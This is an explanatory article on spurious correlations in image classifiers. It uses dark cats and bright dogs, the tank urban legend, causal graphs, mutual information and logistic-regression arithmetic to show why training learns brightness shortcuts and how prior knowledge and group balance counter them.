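# Spurious correlation between lighting and class in training images, and how prior knowledge can correct it

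## What goes wrong when every cat in the training set was photographed in the dark?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and some incidental property of the training data. The link no longer holds when the data come from elsewhere. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects among the incidental properties of images. Lighting is another such property, and it makes a simple example because a photograph's average brightness can describe most of it in one number.

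A program that tells cats from dogs is a classifier. It takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns one of a fixed set of answers, here "cat" or "dog". People collect example photographs and attach the right answer, called the label, to each, rather than writing rules about ears and muzzles. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers, of which a modern neural network has millions, until its answers match the labels. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, minimises the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is, averaged over the training examples.

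A large network can get a low loss simply by memorising its training photographs. The standard check for this is to shuffle the photographs, train on most of them and keep the rest as a held-out test set. A network that has only memorised will do badly on the held-out photographs, so the check works well for detecting memorisation.

### Two thousand photographs

Suppose the collection holds photographs of 1,000 cats, all in the dark, and 1,000 dogs, all in daylight. Someone trains a network on 1,600 of these photographs and holds out the other 400 at random. The rule "dark means cat, bright means dog" gets all 1,600 training photographs right. It also gets the 400 held-out photographs right, since those also show cats in the dark and dogs in daylight.

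The accuracy of the rule "dark means cat, bright means dog" depends on the test set. Each of the four combinations of animal and lighting is a group, and a balanced test set has equally many photographs from each group, say 100 dark cats, 100 bright cats, 100 dark dogs and 100 bright dogs. The rule is right about only the dark cats and the bright dogs, so it scores 200 out of 400, no better than random guessing. If the lighting is the reverse of what it was in training, so that all the cats are bright and all the dogs are dark, the rule is wrong every time.

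For comparison, imagine a second rule that goes by the shape of the animal's head and errs on one animal in twenty, whatever the light. (The 95% is an invented figure.)

| Test | "Dark means cat" | Head-shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 100% | 95% |
| Random held-out split | 100% | 95% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 95% |
| Lighting reversed | 0% | 95% |

Anyone who chose between these two rules by their held-out accuracy would choose the wrong one.

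Dark cats and bright dogs are aligned examples because they follow the correlation, while bright cats and dark dogs are conflicting examples. The brightness rule's accuracy on any set of photographs equals the share of aligned examples in it, so average accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose the collection had instead contained 950 dark cats, 50 bright cats, 950 bright dogs and 50 dark dogs. The rule would be 95% accurate overall but would misclassify every bright cat. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which here is 0%.

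Ye and colleagues set out the same contrast in terms of the loss. Write P(g) for a group's share of the training set and L(g) for the average loss on that group. Ordinary training minimises

average loss = Σ P(g) × L(g),

whereas the worst-group loss is the largest L(g) of any group. With 50 bright cats in 2,000 photographs, mistakes on bright cats carry a weight of 2.5%. In the original collection, with no conflicting examples at all, they carry a weight of zero. This is the case of complete correlation, and in it nothing that happens to bright cats can affect the training loss.

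### Why the held-out photographs give no warning

Testing on a random held-out split measures only how well the classifier will do on more photographs from the same source. If every cat in that source was photographed in the dark, every cat in the held-out set was too. Using a bigger split or reshuffling the data does not help, because the whole collection contains no photographs of cats in good light.

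*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of the photograph dataset ImageNet, describes a real case of this problem. A classifier labelled pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder. Relying on such a feature need not lower the test score, but it can cause unexpected behaviour in use.

The shape of the animal's head is a core feature, a property of the image that really indicates the class. The brightness of the photograph is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious feature, such as "dark means cat." Usage varies. *Spurious Features Everywhere* says that a proper definition is difficult, and calls a correlated feature spurious only once a classifier has learned it. Separating the feature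 from the rule lets us say that a collection contains a spurious feature before anyone has trained a model on it.

In the cat collection, the brightness rule and a perfect head-shape rule would agree on all 2,000 photographs, so the labels cannot be used to choose between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues make this point with coloured digits in *Learning Not to Learn* (2018). When colour and shape both separate the training examples perfectly, many decision boundaries fit equally well, and the problem has no unique answer without further information. They propose adding that information as a single instruction, "Do not learn from color distribution".

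A domain prior is knowledge about the task that does not come from the training examples. For cats and dogs, the prior would be that lighting does not change the species. Priors can come from common sense or from science. *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021) uses one from physics to adapt a network from daytime to night-time images without using any images from the test conditions.

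A prediction is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a stated way. If f is the classifier, x a photograph and t any change of lighting from some agreed range, then f is invariant to those changes when f(t(x)) = f(x) for every x and every t. Augmentation is a familiar way to turn the prior, which is something people know about animals, into invariance, which is a property of a given network. It adds altered copies of the training images (darkened cats, brightened cats) and keeps their labels. Invariance alone does not guarantee accuracy, because a program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly invariant to lighting but right about only half the animals.

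### The tank legend

Teachers of machine learning have long illustrated this failure with a story about tanks. In the best-known version, which Jeff Kaufman tried to trace in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each. As in the cat example, the network scores 100% on the held-out half but only 50%, no better than chance, when the Pentagon tests it on independent photographs. The photographer had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

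Details of the tank story vary. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes aerial photographs of the empty forest in the early morning and of the tanks at noon, so the network learned to detect shadows. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, the network relies on the number of blue pixels in the sky. The writer Gwern collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in another, to tell real tanks from plywood cutouts. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. In a few versions, the network fails on the held-out photographs, but that would be memorisation, a different fault that a held-out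 split does catch.

The story tended to lose its caveats as people repeated it. The Dreyfuses' article called it a "legend". Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in nearly the same words but without that qualifier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, retold it in 2008 as a parable that might or might not be true. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) presents it as fact and cites Yudkowsky.

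Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told a version in which the weather plays no part. In Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, an interview from January 2011, he describes a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, that perfectly separated pictures of forests with and without camouflaged tanks. A few hours later the researchers found that the two rolls of film had developed differently. One set of pictures was a little darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light. This version is perhaps the closest to the cats, since brightness is the only unintended difference. It is also vague, because Minsky says only that it happened at "one of our research institutions". He had just told a similar anecdote about musical scores, in which he spotted the giveaway himself by looking at the corner of the page.

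The best lead on the tank story's origin comes from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on imaging in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In an email to Yudkowsky, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin says the story comes from him. About half a century before the email, he attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up at the end and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had perhaps only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin does not report that anyone tested this.

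Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system for aerial photographs in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The system also put its images through a filter that, according to an earlier report from the same project, removes the absolute brightness scale. If this is the right system, it may not have been able to use overall brightness even in principle. On this reconstruction, people who retold the story turned Fredkin's question into a statement of fact, and later tellers added the failed demonstration and the embarrassed generals.

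Gwern concludes that the episode probably never happened, and certainly not as people usually tell it. Much of the case rests on the lack of any report of the failure, named researcher or witness. That lack is slightly weaker evidence than usual because the Army did classify the paperwork. But the conclusion still looks sound, because Kanal was free to reminisce and mentioned no failure, and the versions of the story disagree about nearly every detail.

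### How common is the real thing?

Gwern's second conclusion, that dataset bias (systematic quirks in how people collected their data) is real but exaggerated by the tank story, is more open to dispute. Writing about the networks of 2017, Gwern points out that practitioners commonly standardise pixel values before training, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness, and that they augment their images heavily. They also tend to start from a network already trained on about a million varied photographs in a thousand classes, where no simple shortcut works for long. And they can examine what the network responds to, as Henderson and Rothe did with a photograph of a tank in *Picasso* (2017). Covering the sky did not change the network's answer, but covering parts of the treads made it far less certain. In 2011, Torralba and Efros took a car classifier trained on one photograph collection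 and tested it on cars from another, and its score fell from 57% to 36%. Gwern reads this as a real loss, but far from total failure.

There are better examples than the fifty-year-old fiction, although Gwern also argues that people would have them if the problem were so serious. Gwern's own page quotes Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier, which had seemed surprisingly good, was using the bubbles instead of the insects. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports a horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark, though a deep network on the same task did not. Ye and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals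 Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a model that misclassified a land bird as a waterbird because there was water behind it.

The story may well exaggerate how often a useless system reaches the customer, but a network can learn the wrong feature as easily as in the story when the data allow it. Several of the defences on Gwern's list depend on varied data, which the cat collection lacks because every cat was photographed in the dark.

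The training set of cats photographed in the dark is a thought experiment, but researchers have run close versions of it. Kim and colleagues sorted images of cats and dogs by how bright or dark the animals were. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman deliberately re-created the tank legend with images of bright tanks and dark forests.

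## How does lighting come to be correlated with the label?

Lighting can become correlated with the label by accident. Suppose a student needs 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and photographs the cats at a shelter on a winter evening and the dogs at a park the next morning. The cat pictures will be dark and the dog pictures bright. The same correlation could also arise in other ways, and the cause matters because it determines whether the correlation will still hold when people use the classifier.

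A causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B, helps distinguish these causes. In every version of the cat example, one arrow leads to the photograph from the species, which determines the shape of the head, and another from the light, which determines the brightness. The versions differ in what connects the species to the light.

### The collection procedure

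The student's graph is

species → session → light → photograph.

The student chose the session according to the species, and the session determined the lighting. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, also use dark cats and bright dogs as an example, though they mean fur colour. They explain that the species influences the colour in the dataset, and not the reverse, because people choose images for the animal they show. People will put up with an imbalance in fur colour, but nobody would accept a badly wrong ratio of cats to dogs to get the colours right.

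Sometimes people knowingly accept the imbalance. Reimers and colleagues describe a driver-assistance camera that estimates the risk of aquaplaning, when tyres lose their grip on standing water. Pictures of safe roads are easy to get anywhere, but driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so those pictures have to come from a special facility. The background therefore predicts the label.

Chance can also produce a correlation. Ye and colleagues list sampling noise, the random variation in which examples end up in a dataset, among the sources of spurious correlations. If ten photographs of cats and ten of dogs each have an even chance of being dark or bright, lighting will separate the species perfectly in about one collection in 524,000. But if all the cats are photographed in one session and all the dogs in another, and each session is equally likely to take place by day or by night, lighting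 will separate them perfectly half the time. Taking a thousand photographs per session does not make this less likely, because the light varies between sessions but hardly at all within them.

A collector can also create the correlation by choosing among photographs that already exist. The graph is then

species → kept ← light.

If a website has as many dark pictures as bright ones of both cats and dogs, but users vote for dark pictures of cats and bright pictures of dogs, someone who downloads only the popular pictures gets a correlation that the full website does not have. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls this selection and illustrates it with film reviews. If a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score.

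Such correlations hold only for images collected by the procedure that produced them. A pet owner taking photos with a phone does not follow the student's timetable, so in those photos lighting is no longer correlated with the label.

### A common cause

In the second kind of graph, something else determines both the species and the light:

species ← place → light.

Suppose that at a shelter 90% of the animals photographed are cats and 90% of the photographs are dark, whatever the animal. At a park, both figures are 10%. If we combine equal numbers of photographs from the two places, 82% are aligned, meaning that they are dark and show a cat or are bright and show another animal. But once we know where a photograph was taken, its lighting gives no further information about the animal. At the shelter, for example, 90% of the dark photographs and 90% of the bright ones show cats.

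Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, in which some regions are over-represented for some labels because data are easier to collect there. They contrast it with a collection of tissue slides for detecting tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, so the hospital affects how a slide looks, but Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as independent of the label. A place can produce a spurious correlation only if it is linked to both the label and the appearance.

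Whether such a correlation persists in new images depends on the mix of places where they are taken. Veitch and colleagues model the change by holding the causal arrows fixed and letting the distribution of the common cause vary, as when books are rare among the products in training but common in use. The 82% would stay the same for a pet classifier used on photos from the same shelter and park in the same proportions. In a veterinary surgery where every animal sits under the same lamp, brightness would not help predict the label.

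### A real regularity

Some animals are active at night, and photographs of them in the wild are mostly night photographs:

species → hours of activity → light.

Pahuja, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Reviving the Context*, checked this in iWildCam2020-WILDS, a collection of pictures from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by an animal's movement or body heat. They found that the mix of the ten most common species in the training set differed significantly between day (5 a.m. to 7 p.m.) and night. Careless photography did not cause this difference, and better sampling of the same forests would not remove it.

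The link between lighting and species should persist as long as the animals keep their habits and the classifier is used only on photographs taken in the wild. It would not hold for a nocturnal animal photographed at noon in a zoo. Pahuja and colleagues treat the time of day as useful context for recognising species, which it is for some tasks.

### Correlations in the world and in the sample

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) divide these correlations into two kinds. They distinguish the true distribution of everything one could observe from a distorted version of it, from which a dataset is drawn. A correlation is world-induced if it exists in the true distribution, like that between waterbirds and water. It is sampling-induced if it exists only in the distorted version, as when every picture of a waterbird carries a photographer's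 signature and no picture of a landbird does. They attribute all sampling-induced correlations to selection bias in a broad sense. Most are accidental, but attackers sometimes introduce them to corrupt a model, and researchers sometimes do so to test one.

The correlation from the student's two sessions is clearly sampling-induced, and the one from nocturnal animals is clearly world-induced. A common cause can produce either kind. The correlation is world-induced if it arises because farm cats live in dim barns, but sampling-induced if it arises from the choice of one dim shelter.

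The same pair of variables can have different causal graphs. Steinmann and colleagues draw the waterbird example with a common cause, since a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Kaur and colleagues say the label causes the background in Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, because its makers assigned land or water backgrounds according to the bird. The two graphs are compatible because the first describes birds and the second describes how people built that dataset.

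There is more disagreement about the word "spurious". Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious whenever it involves a feature that the task is not meant to rely on, even if the correlation holds everywhere. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two meanings, "non-causal" and "non-robust". Darkness does not turn an animal into a nocturnal species, so the correlation between darkness and species is non-causal, but it may be robust in the forest. Brightness in the student's collection is spurious in both senses. Steinmann and colleagues also object that the definition by Ye and colleagues does not cover a correlation of exactly one. A definition should cover this case, since the cats in the dark are an example of it.

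It is usually impossible to tell from the photographs alone which graph produced them. Every graph above could yield the same 1,000 dark cats and 1,000 bright dogs. Kaur and colleagues explain that a statistical test can detect a correlation between an incidental feature and the label, but outside special conditions it cannot determine how the correlation arose. Somebody who knows how the images were collected has to identify the graph. This affects the remedy, because Kaur and colleagues prove that no single fixed constraint on what a network learns is right for every graph.

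### Measuring the correlation

Kim and colleagues state the condition for a harmful bias with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Write B for the brightness of a photograph (dark or bright) and L for its label. The condition is

I(B; L) in training ≫ I(B; L) in use ≈ 0.

Reimers and colleagues put the same idea without the magnitudes: B and L are dependent in the training set and independent in use.

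The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When half the animals are cats, the label contains exactly 1 bit, so brightness can reveal at most that much. The general formula is

I(B; L) = Σ P(b, l) × log₂[ P(b, l) / (P(b) × P(l)) ],

where the sum runs over the four groups. Let p be the share of aligned photographs, and suppose the exceptions are split evenly between bright cats and dark dogs. Each aligned group then has probability p/2 and each conflicting group (1 − p)/2. Half the photographs are dark and half show cats, so P(b) × P(l) is always 1/4. The formula becomes

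I(B; L) = p × log₂(2p) + (1 − p) × log₂(2(1 − p)).

At p = 0.95 this gives 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322, or about 0.71 bit. At p = 1 the second term is zero and the result is 1 bit.

| Aligned share | Exceptions in 2,000 photographs | Mutual information | Accuracy of "dark means cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 99% | 20 | 0.92 bit | 99% |
| 95% | 100 | 0.71 bit | 95% |
| 75% | 500 | 0.19 bit | 75% |
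| 50% | 1,000 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0% | 2,000 | 1 bit | 0% |

The 0.08-bit gap between the first two rows understates how much they differ. According to *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), a training set must contain examples that break the correlation for a model to tell spurious features from those that stay reliable. Twenty exceptions are few, but they give a learner some evidence for making that distinction.

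The condition does not cover the last row, where the lighting in use is the reverse of the lighting in training. Mutual information is again a full bit, not near zero as the condition requires, yet the brightness rule gets every animal wrong. Mutual information measures how well brightness can predict the species, but not which species appears in the brighter images. Near-zero information in use is the ordinary case of failure, and a reversal is a worse one.

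Brightness is continuous, and sorting it into dark and bright can only lose information. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits on what a network could get from the exact brightness.

Correlations in ordinary collections can be much weaker. Kim and colleagues sorted a public set of 25,000 cat and dog pictures by the colour of the animal and set aside the ambiguous ones. That left 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, and 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats. The first group is about 60% of the total, which gives roughly 0.03 bit of mutual information between colour and species if cats and dogs were equally common and the exceptions were evenly split between them. The researchers had to train on one of the two groups alone to get a strong bias.

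### Camera traps, skin lesions and X-rays

Camera traps offer the closest real counterpart to the cats in the dark. Besides the day-night difference that Pahuja and colleagues measured, *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images* describes a collection with only 20 daytime pictures of hares. The researchers trained separate models for day and night and left hares out of the daytime one, so it could not label any animal a hare, however clearly the picture showed one. In this case, the researchers built the correlation between lighting and label into the system.

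Night pictures from these cameras differ from day pictures in more than brightness. The cameras use infrared at night, which produces entirely black and white images (*Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology*, 2024). Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues, working with trail cameras in Texas, found that the infrared flash washed out much of the background, and they told night from day by the near-absence of colour (*An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, 2020). A network could use the same cue to recognise night, and brightening or darkening the daytime pictures would not remove it.

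None of this shows that a network actually used darkness to identify species. Moallem and colleagues saw little or no bird activity in their night images, so a network could have learned that shortcut, but they trained separate networks for day and night. The pair reached 96% accuracy, against 91% for a combined network. The gap suggests that day and night images were too different for one network to classify as well, but it doesn't show whether the combined network used darkness as evidence about the animals.

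They did find networks using other features of the scene. Networks trained on other camera-trap collections reported animals in nearly all of the empty Texas pictures. The researchers suspected the water fountain that stood in every picture. When they painted it out digitally, the networks began to classify such pictures correctly as empty. The researchers' own first models were highly sensitive to the background and to daytime shadows, and also reported animals in empty pictures. Choosing empty training pictures from across the whole day reduced these errors. The shadows are the closest example here of a lighting shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than for the fountain because nobody removed the shadows from a picture to see whether the classification changed.

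Tests at new sites do not isolate the effect of lighting either. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from twenty camera traps and found that classifiers did poorly at locations that were not in the training data. A new location changes both the background and the overall lighting, so the drop cannot be attributed to lighting alone. According to *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which introduces a night-infrared test collection from Japan, no earlier framework could test changes of region, camera placement, image type and illumination together on one dataset. Networks can also misclassify an animal they have located. Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, examined pictures of reedbuck, an African antelope, that their network had mistaken for other species. In most of them, the network had located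 the animal but failed to find the features that distinguish it.

In images of skin lesions, the cue comes from the doctor. Reimers and colleagues report that dermatologists sometimes draw a scale beside a lesion they suspect is malignant, because the lesion's growth is informative. In the causal graph, the lesion's appearance affects the doctor's suspicion, which affects whether the doctor draws a scale. Reimers and colleagues assume that this link is absent when the classifier is used, which is reasonable for an app that patients point at their own skin. The link would persist in a clinic where dermatologists keep drawing scales, and a classifier could score well there by repeating the suspicion of the doctor it was meant to assist. Reimers and colleagues establish how the cue gets into the data, but their experiments use synthetic data and pictures of cats and dogs, so they don't show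 whether any lesion classifier relied on it.

There is stronger evidence that the pneumonia detectors used their cue, the metal tokens, but it is second-hand. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study, and Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic models depended on hospital identifiers. The hospital is a common cause of the token and the label. A token can help predict pneumonia only if the disease is more frequent in one hospital's scans than in another's, and the prediction fails when the classifier is used at a hospital with different tokens or a different share of sick patients. The scans with tokens also contained the signs of pneumonia.

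## Why does training pick brightness over the shape of the animal?

Like the chest scans, the 1,000 dark photographs contained both the right feature, the cats' heads, and the wrong one, brightness. A network could have learned from the heads instead.

The loss doesn't favor brightness over head shape, because the brightness rule and a perfect head-shape rule agree on every image in the collection. The two rules have the same average loss whenever they are equally confident, and either can bring that loss arbitrarily close to zero.

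When the data allow several solutions, which one training reaches depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others.

### Features that are easy to extract

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This procedure tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a family of theories based on this bias, in which the spurious feature and the genuine one both predict the label perfectly, but the spurious one has a simpler, more nearly linear relation to it. Average brightness fits that description well, since computing it only requires adding up the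 pixels. The shape of a head depends on how thousands of pixels are arranged, and the arrangement changes whenever the cat turns.

A simple feature also takes little room to store. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) pasted a small blue square onto 90% of the photographs of blonde celebrities and trained a network to recognise blonde hair. They then trained a second network to rebuild each photograph from the first one's internal summary of it. The rebuilt photographs showed the square in sharp detail, but the faces in those with the square looked much alike and little like the originals. When the researchers shrank the layer that held the summary, heatmaps of the network's activity concentrated more on the square. Brightness takes even less room than the square, because a single number can record it.

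"Simple" is a loose word, so *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with availability, which can be varied in an experiment. A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, and its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. The researchers generated artificial data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature was right 90% of the time or less, then amplified the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks did this more.

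In photographs, the counterpart of amplification is size. Hermann and colleagues drew images of a circle and a square whose colours both gave clues to the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the colour of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with added land or water backgrounds, and tested them on birds against the wrong background. Accuracy rose when they shrank the background, cut patches out of it or removed its colour. A change of lighting alters nearly every pixel, while the cat's head may cover a tenth of them. If larger features are more available, brightness should be about as available as a feature can be, although Hermann and colleagues did not test it.

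### Two features and two weights

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, shows the mechanism in a few lines of arithmetic. Describe each photograph by two numbers. The lighting number b is +3 for a dark photograph and −3 for a bright one, and the shape number s is +1 for a cat's head and −1 for a dog's. Both are perfectly predictive in training, and the larger size of b stands for its greater availability. The classifier computes

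score = w_b × b + w_s × s

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Training has to find the weights w_b and w_s.

Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The margin m = y × score measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A dark cat is the point (3, 1) and a bright dog is (−3, −1), so multiplying by the label turns every training photograph into (3, 1). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

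η × (3, 1) / (1 + e^m).

Each training update points in the direction (3, 1), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training lasts. With a weight of 3 on brightness and 1 on shape, a bright cat scores 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8, so the classifier labels it "dog".

Training gives a larger feature a proportionally larger weight, and the classifier then multiplies the feature by that weight, so a feature three times as large contributes nine times as much to the score. A dark cat scores 10, of which 9 comes from the lighting.

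The factor 1/(1 + e^m) also matters. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, because photographs that the classifier already gets right with confidence have little loss left to remove. With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes the brightness weight to 1.5 and the shape weight to 0.5, which makes the margin 5 and the factor 0.0067. If the photographs had carried no lighting information, the shape weight would also have reached 0.5, but the margin would have been only 0.5 and the factor 0.38. Brightness therefore makes the next adjustment to the shape weight 56 times smaller.

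This effect is called gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) analysed it in networks trained with the usual classification loss, which learn only some of the predictive features. Hermann and colleagues object that the analysis measures a feature's strength in a way that mixes predictivity with availability. Their objection doesn't affect the cat example, because both features predict the class perfectly and differ only in availability.

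*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes the competition between features as a difference in how fast the network learns them. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits the task into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. For a very wide network and a squared-error loss, the remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If lighting and shape varied independently, with sizes of 3 and 1, their eigenvalues in a linear model would be 9 and 1. When the error on lighting had fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, the error on shape would still be at 46%.

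Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, features belonging to large clusters of training examples have large eigenvalues. They also measured a trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs, and found that the kernel matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones. This match is more informative than the network's own agreement with the shortcut labels, which is expected because the researchers chose those labels by inspecting its test predictions.

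Hermann and colleagues report that linear models have almost no bias towards available features, which seems to contradict the arithmetic above, since logistic regression is a linear model. The difference probably comes from the data. Their two classes overlap, so no weights classify every example correctly, and there is a single best pair of finite weights. Tripling a feature then divides its best weight by three. Dark cats and bright dogs don't overlap, so no finite pair is best, and the ratio of the weights depends on the path training takes.

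### What a few bright cats change

Now suppose that 5% of the photographs break the pattern, as in the collection with 50 bright cats and 50 dark dogs. Multiplying each of these exceptions by its label gives the point (−3, 1).

Consider the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every photograph a margin of at least 1. It must satisfy

3w_b + w_s ≥ 1 and −3w_b + w_s ≥ 1.

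Any lighting weight other than zero helps one group and hurts the other, so the shape weight has to grow to compensate. The smallest solution is w_b = 0 and w_s = 1, which uses shape alone. This solution is the same whether there is one exception or a thousand. Nagarajan and colleagues build on earlier theory showing that gradient descent on separable data like these approaches the maximum-margin classifier if it runs forever.

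Training starts in a very different direction. At zero weights, every photograph has equal influence, so the first step follows the average of the points, which is 0.95 × (3, 1) + 0.05 × (−3, 1) = (2.7, 1). With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 1.35 and 0.5. A bright cat now scores −3.55, so the classifier gets every exception wrong and has 95% accuracy overall.

On the second step, the exceptions supply about five sixths of the pull on the weights, because the other photographs have almost no loss left. But the exceptions are only 5% of the photographs being averaged, so the shape weight gains only 0.06, compared with 0.5 on the first step. The lighting weight falls by 0.12.

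The lighting weight never falls to zero. Once all the margins are large, the loss on a photograph is close to e^(−m), and the lighting weight stops moving when the pulls of the two kinds of photograph cancel:

0.95 × e^(−(w_s + 3w_b)) = 0.05 × e^(−(w_s − 3w_b)).

This gives e^(6w_b) = 19, so w_b settles at about 0.49 and lighting raises or lowers every score by about 1.5. Shape eventually outweighs lighting only because its weight keeps growing. But each step is proportional to the remaining loss, so growth slows as the loss shrinks, and the shape weight increases only with the logarithm of training time.

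Nagarajan and colleagues solve a version exactly, with both features of size 1 and the loss e^(−m). Let p be the share of aligned examples, q = 1 − p the share of conflicting ones, and t the training time (the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate). The margin is then A = ln(1 + 2pt) on the aligned examples and C = ln(1 + 2qt) on the conflicting ones, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is

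(A − C) / (A + C).

For p = 0.95 the formula gives these values:

| Training time t | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.05 |

Halving the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature requires roughly squaring the training time. Nobody trains for that long, so the classifier keeps part of the shortcut. With p = 0.5 the ratio is zero from the start, so giving the exceptions more weight in the loss is a natural remedy.

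### Statistical and geometric skews

Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow recovery the effect of a statistical skew, because it comes from how many examples each group has. To isolate it in real networks, they built a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with the aligned spurious feature and once with the conflicting one. They then copied the aligned images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying an image adds no new point for a classifier to separate, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained with the copies still relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs of objects. In the photograph experiment, even the network trained on the balanced set was not fully robust, and the researchers suspect further causes that their theory does not cover.

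A second skew survives unlimited training. In the arithmetic above all cats have the same shape number, but real cats vary, and some have turned their heads away. Suppose one dark cat in the collection has a shape number of only 0.2, while all the bright cats and dark dogs are easy, with shape numbers of 1 and −1. A classifier that uses shape alone now needs w_s = 5 to give the awkward cat a margin of 1. Weights of 0.22 for lighting and 1.67 for shape do the same job, and they are much smaller:

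- the awkward dark cat scores 0.22 × 3 + 1.67 × 0.2 = 1,
- an easy bright cat scores 0.22 × (−3) + 1.67 × 1 = 1.

So the maximum-margin classifier does use lighting. It classifies every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions, but it gives a bright cat with its head turned away a score of about −0.33 and labels it a dog.

This is a geometric skew, which arises because a large group of photographs usually contains more hard-to-fit animals than a small one, and so needs larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit digits and object photographs grow with the number of images, but did not prove that they must. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. With a spurious feature of size 1, the informal version of their theorem puts the spurious weight of the maximum-margin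 classifier between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole collection, r is 1 and the spurious weight is at most zero. When r is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6.

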